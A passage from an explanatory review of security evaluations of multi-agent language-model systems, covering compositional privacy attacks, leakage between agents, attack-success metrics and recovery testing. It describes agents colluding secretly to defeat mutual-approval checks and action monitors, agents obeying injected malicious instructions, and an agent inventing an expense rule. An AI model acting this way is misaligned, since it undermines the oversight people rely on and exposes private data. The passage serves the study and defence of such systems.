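Interaction can also make a system safer. When the orchestrator in the browser tests worked with one general-purpose agent instead of specialists, the pair completed 5% of the harmful tasks, half the rate of a single agent working alone. None of the four categories describes this result. A developer who expects only harm from interaction could remove a connection that makes the system safer.

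### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies a composition-induced effect, in which an attacker combines answers from several agents to infer private information that none of them has. In the paper's example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can then infer that he is privately worried about his heart.

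Across 119 scenarios, the attacker uncovered the secret in more than 60% of sensitive cases when the agents' only defence was to reason before answering. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

The attacker links the three agents by combining their answers, so the agents need never communicate with each other. Cutting connections between them would therefore not stop the attack, but adding some helped. When the agents shared a record of the attacker's questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86–90% of the sensitive requests. Harmless requests still succeeded 66–70% of the time, compared with 64–76% when the agents only reasoned before answering.

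Letting the attacker question any two of the agents but not the third is a better control than giving one agent all three tables, because an agent with all three could work out the secret by itself. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues praise a study of split instructions that tested single fragments as well as the combination.

### Properties that one agent cannot have

Two agents that are supposed to check each other can fail by secretly coordinating. If they do, approval from both is no better a check on a payment than approval from one. A single agent can't fail this way because it has no other agent to coordinate with.

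*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent, using the same access checks and scoring for both. It reports two measures as "not applicable" to the single agent because it treats information sharing as a property of relations between agents. Scoring the single agent as perfectly safe on those measures would have made every team look worse.

A better test keeps the group the same and changes one relation. For the two approvers, a tester could block their private channel and see whether they still agree as often on bad payments. If they do, the cause may be a shared model or a shared source of false information. Yang and colleagues count *MESA*, which removed and masked individual channels, among the evaluations that made this kind of comparison.

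### More agents, more chances

Even a comparison with a single agent can mislead. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious instruction 10% of the time, and four such agents each read it once without communicating. The chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. This system would be more than three times as vulnerable as a single agent, even though its agents never interacted. A fairer comparison would let the single agent read the instruction four times, provided that its attempts were also independent.

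*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) avoids much of this problem by testing what a message does to one agent. The researchers let the earlier agents do their work and then freeze the result. The next agent receives the real message, no message, or a placebo in the same format, with the same resources and opportunities to act each time. If it behaves dangerously after the real message but not after the placebo, the message's content is probably responsible. If both have the same effect, receiving any message may be enough to cause it.

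The answer also depends on what the tester measures. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, compared single agents with teams on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. They looked for private data in three places:

| Where private data appeared | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
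| Any of final answer, messages or shared memory | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Working as a team reduced leakage by more than a third on the first measure but increased it by more than half on the last. In one healthcare case, a scheduling agent sent the user an appointment confirmation that leaked no private data, but it had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

The two results measure different dangers. El Yagoubi and colleagues count data as leaked if the receiving agent didn't need it, even if nobody outside the system saw it. That is a sensible standard for a hospital that must limit internal access to records. A patient might care more about the first row, which is also the only one the researchers consider a fair technical comparison between one agent and several.

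### An audit of 44 evaluations

Yang and colleagues then examined the 44 works in their collection whose main contribution is an evaluation of security. Few included the comparison needed to show what interaction contributed:

- In 21 works, a test on a single agent would have made sense for at least one effect. Six included one.
- In 36 works, at least one effect had no single-agent equivalent, so the test should have varied a relation within the group. Twelve did this.

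The two groups add up to more than 44 because many works studied both kinds of effect. The works without such a comparison can show that an attack succeeds, but not that it succeeds because the agents interact, so they give a developer little reason to believe that redesigning the connections would help.

The attack success rate, which 13 of the works calculated, is also defined differently across papers. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if any agent carries out a harmful action. The 10% and 38% reported for the browser tasks count only harmful tasks that the agents finished. Including unfinished tasks in which an agent did something harmful would raise those figures to 24% and 58%. The two-specialist team would then look 2.4 times as vulnerable as the single agent, instead of 3.8 times.

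Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, use another definition of a successful attack. They built a financial service with seven specialist agents and compared attacked runs with clean ones. They count an attack as successful if the corrupted agent acts and the system completes the task without blocking it. The final decision doesn't have to be wrong, because they measure the damage separately.

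They also measure how far harm spreads:

amplification = global harm / local harm

Local harm is the change in the agents or channels under attack, and global harm is the total change across all agents. Separating the two is a good idea because the attacks that succeeded most often did not do the most damage. But the ratio of global to local harm may be higher simply because an attack has fewer targets. If an attack changes all seven agents equally and the changes are added up, the ratio is 7 with one target but only 2.3 with three. This could partly explain why attacks on a single specialist had the highest amplification. The comparison with a clean run also isolates only the effect of the attack, not the effect of having several agents.

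### Records that don't show causes

Twenty of the 44 evaluations used full records of what the agents did. Yang and colleagues found that only one of these reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Without such a graph, it can be hard to tell which earlier step caused the harm, as the attempts to trace failures through logs showed. A researcher could test a suspected cause by undoing that step and rerunning the later ones.

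Many of the works also left out basic details. Only 18 reported exactly how many agents they used, and 32 gave information about the language model. Both can change the result, as the experiments on network shape showed, so another team would struggle to reproduce some of these evaluations.

Another problem is that each evaluation tends to have its own format for tasks, attacks and records. Hagag and colleagues built ORBIT to let researchers change the attack, defence, topology or memory while keeping everything else fixed. In their tests, two defences that checked agents' actions cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on one set of coding tasks. Testing a different type of attack showed that the same defences gave no measurable protection against colluding agents, perhaps because each agent's actions looked acceptable separately.

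### Strangers and clean-ups

In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the group's membership was fixed from the start. The other two let agents create a limited number of new agents, all under the same administrator. None tested what happens when an agent from another company joins, earns trust and later loses its access. A restaurant that finds a new supplier's agent through A2A therefore can't learn much from these evaluations about which agents to admit or how to remove them.

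Recovery has received less attention than prevention and containment. Yang and colleagues don't say how many evaluations test it, but they point out that stopping an attack doesn't undo the changes it has already made. In the expense system, deleting the conversation in which the agent invented a rule about receipts would leave the rule in memory. Other agents might have copied it into summaries, and somebody would still have to find the payments that relied on it.

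A recovery test would let a fault spread, remove its source, clean up the system and then assign new tasks. The system would pass only if no agent still relied on the false information or kept any power the attack had given it. This takes longer than counting successful attacks, which may be one reason researchers seldom do it.

### Published attacks and real risks

Like Chu's survey of threats, the review mainly covers published attacks rather than observed incidents, so it shows what researchers have studied, not where the danger is. Ten of the 44 evaluations used games of deception or negotiation, which are convenient for studying manipulation. This may help explain why the manipulation row of the table is so full.

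Publication bias probably makes matters worse. A paper about an attack that works is usually easier to publish than one about an attack that fails. If ten teams tried an attack and two succeeded, a review might find only those two. Counting papers can't correct this, and neither can sorting them into established and emerging works, since the same bias affects both groups. The collection also inherits any faults in the original studies' methods. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of security research on language models, deliberately reports such faults only in aggregate, so a reader can't use it to discount particular papers.

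Like the scores in the comparison of 16 security frameworks, the codes depend on judgement. Yang and colleagues assigned them, and another team might draw the boundaries elsewhere. For example, their list of 44 evaluations leaves out Hagag and colleagues' comparison of single agents with teams, although they cite it. Including it would change the count of works with a single-agent test from six out of 21 to seven out of 22. That is still under a third, so the main criticism doesn't depend on this choice.
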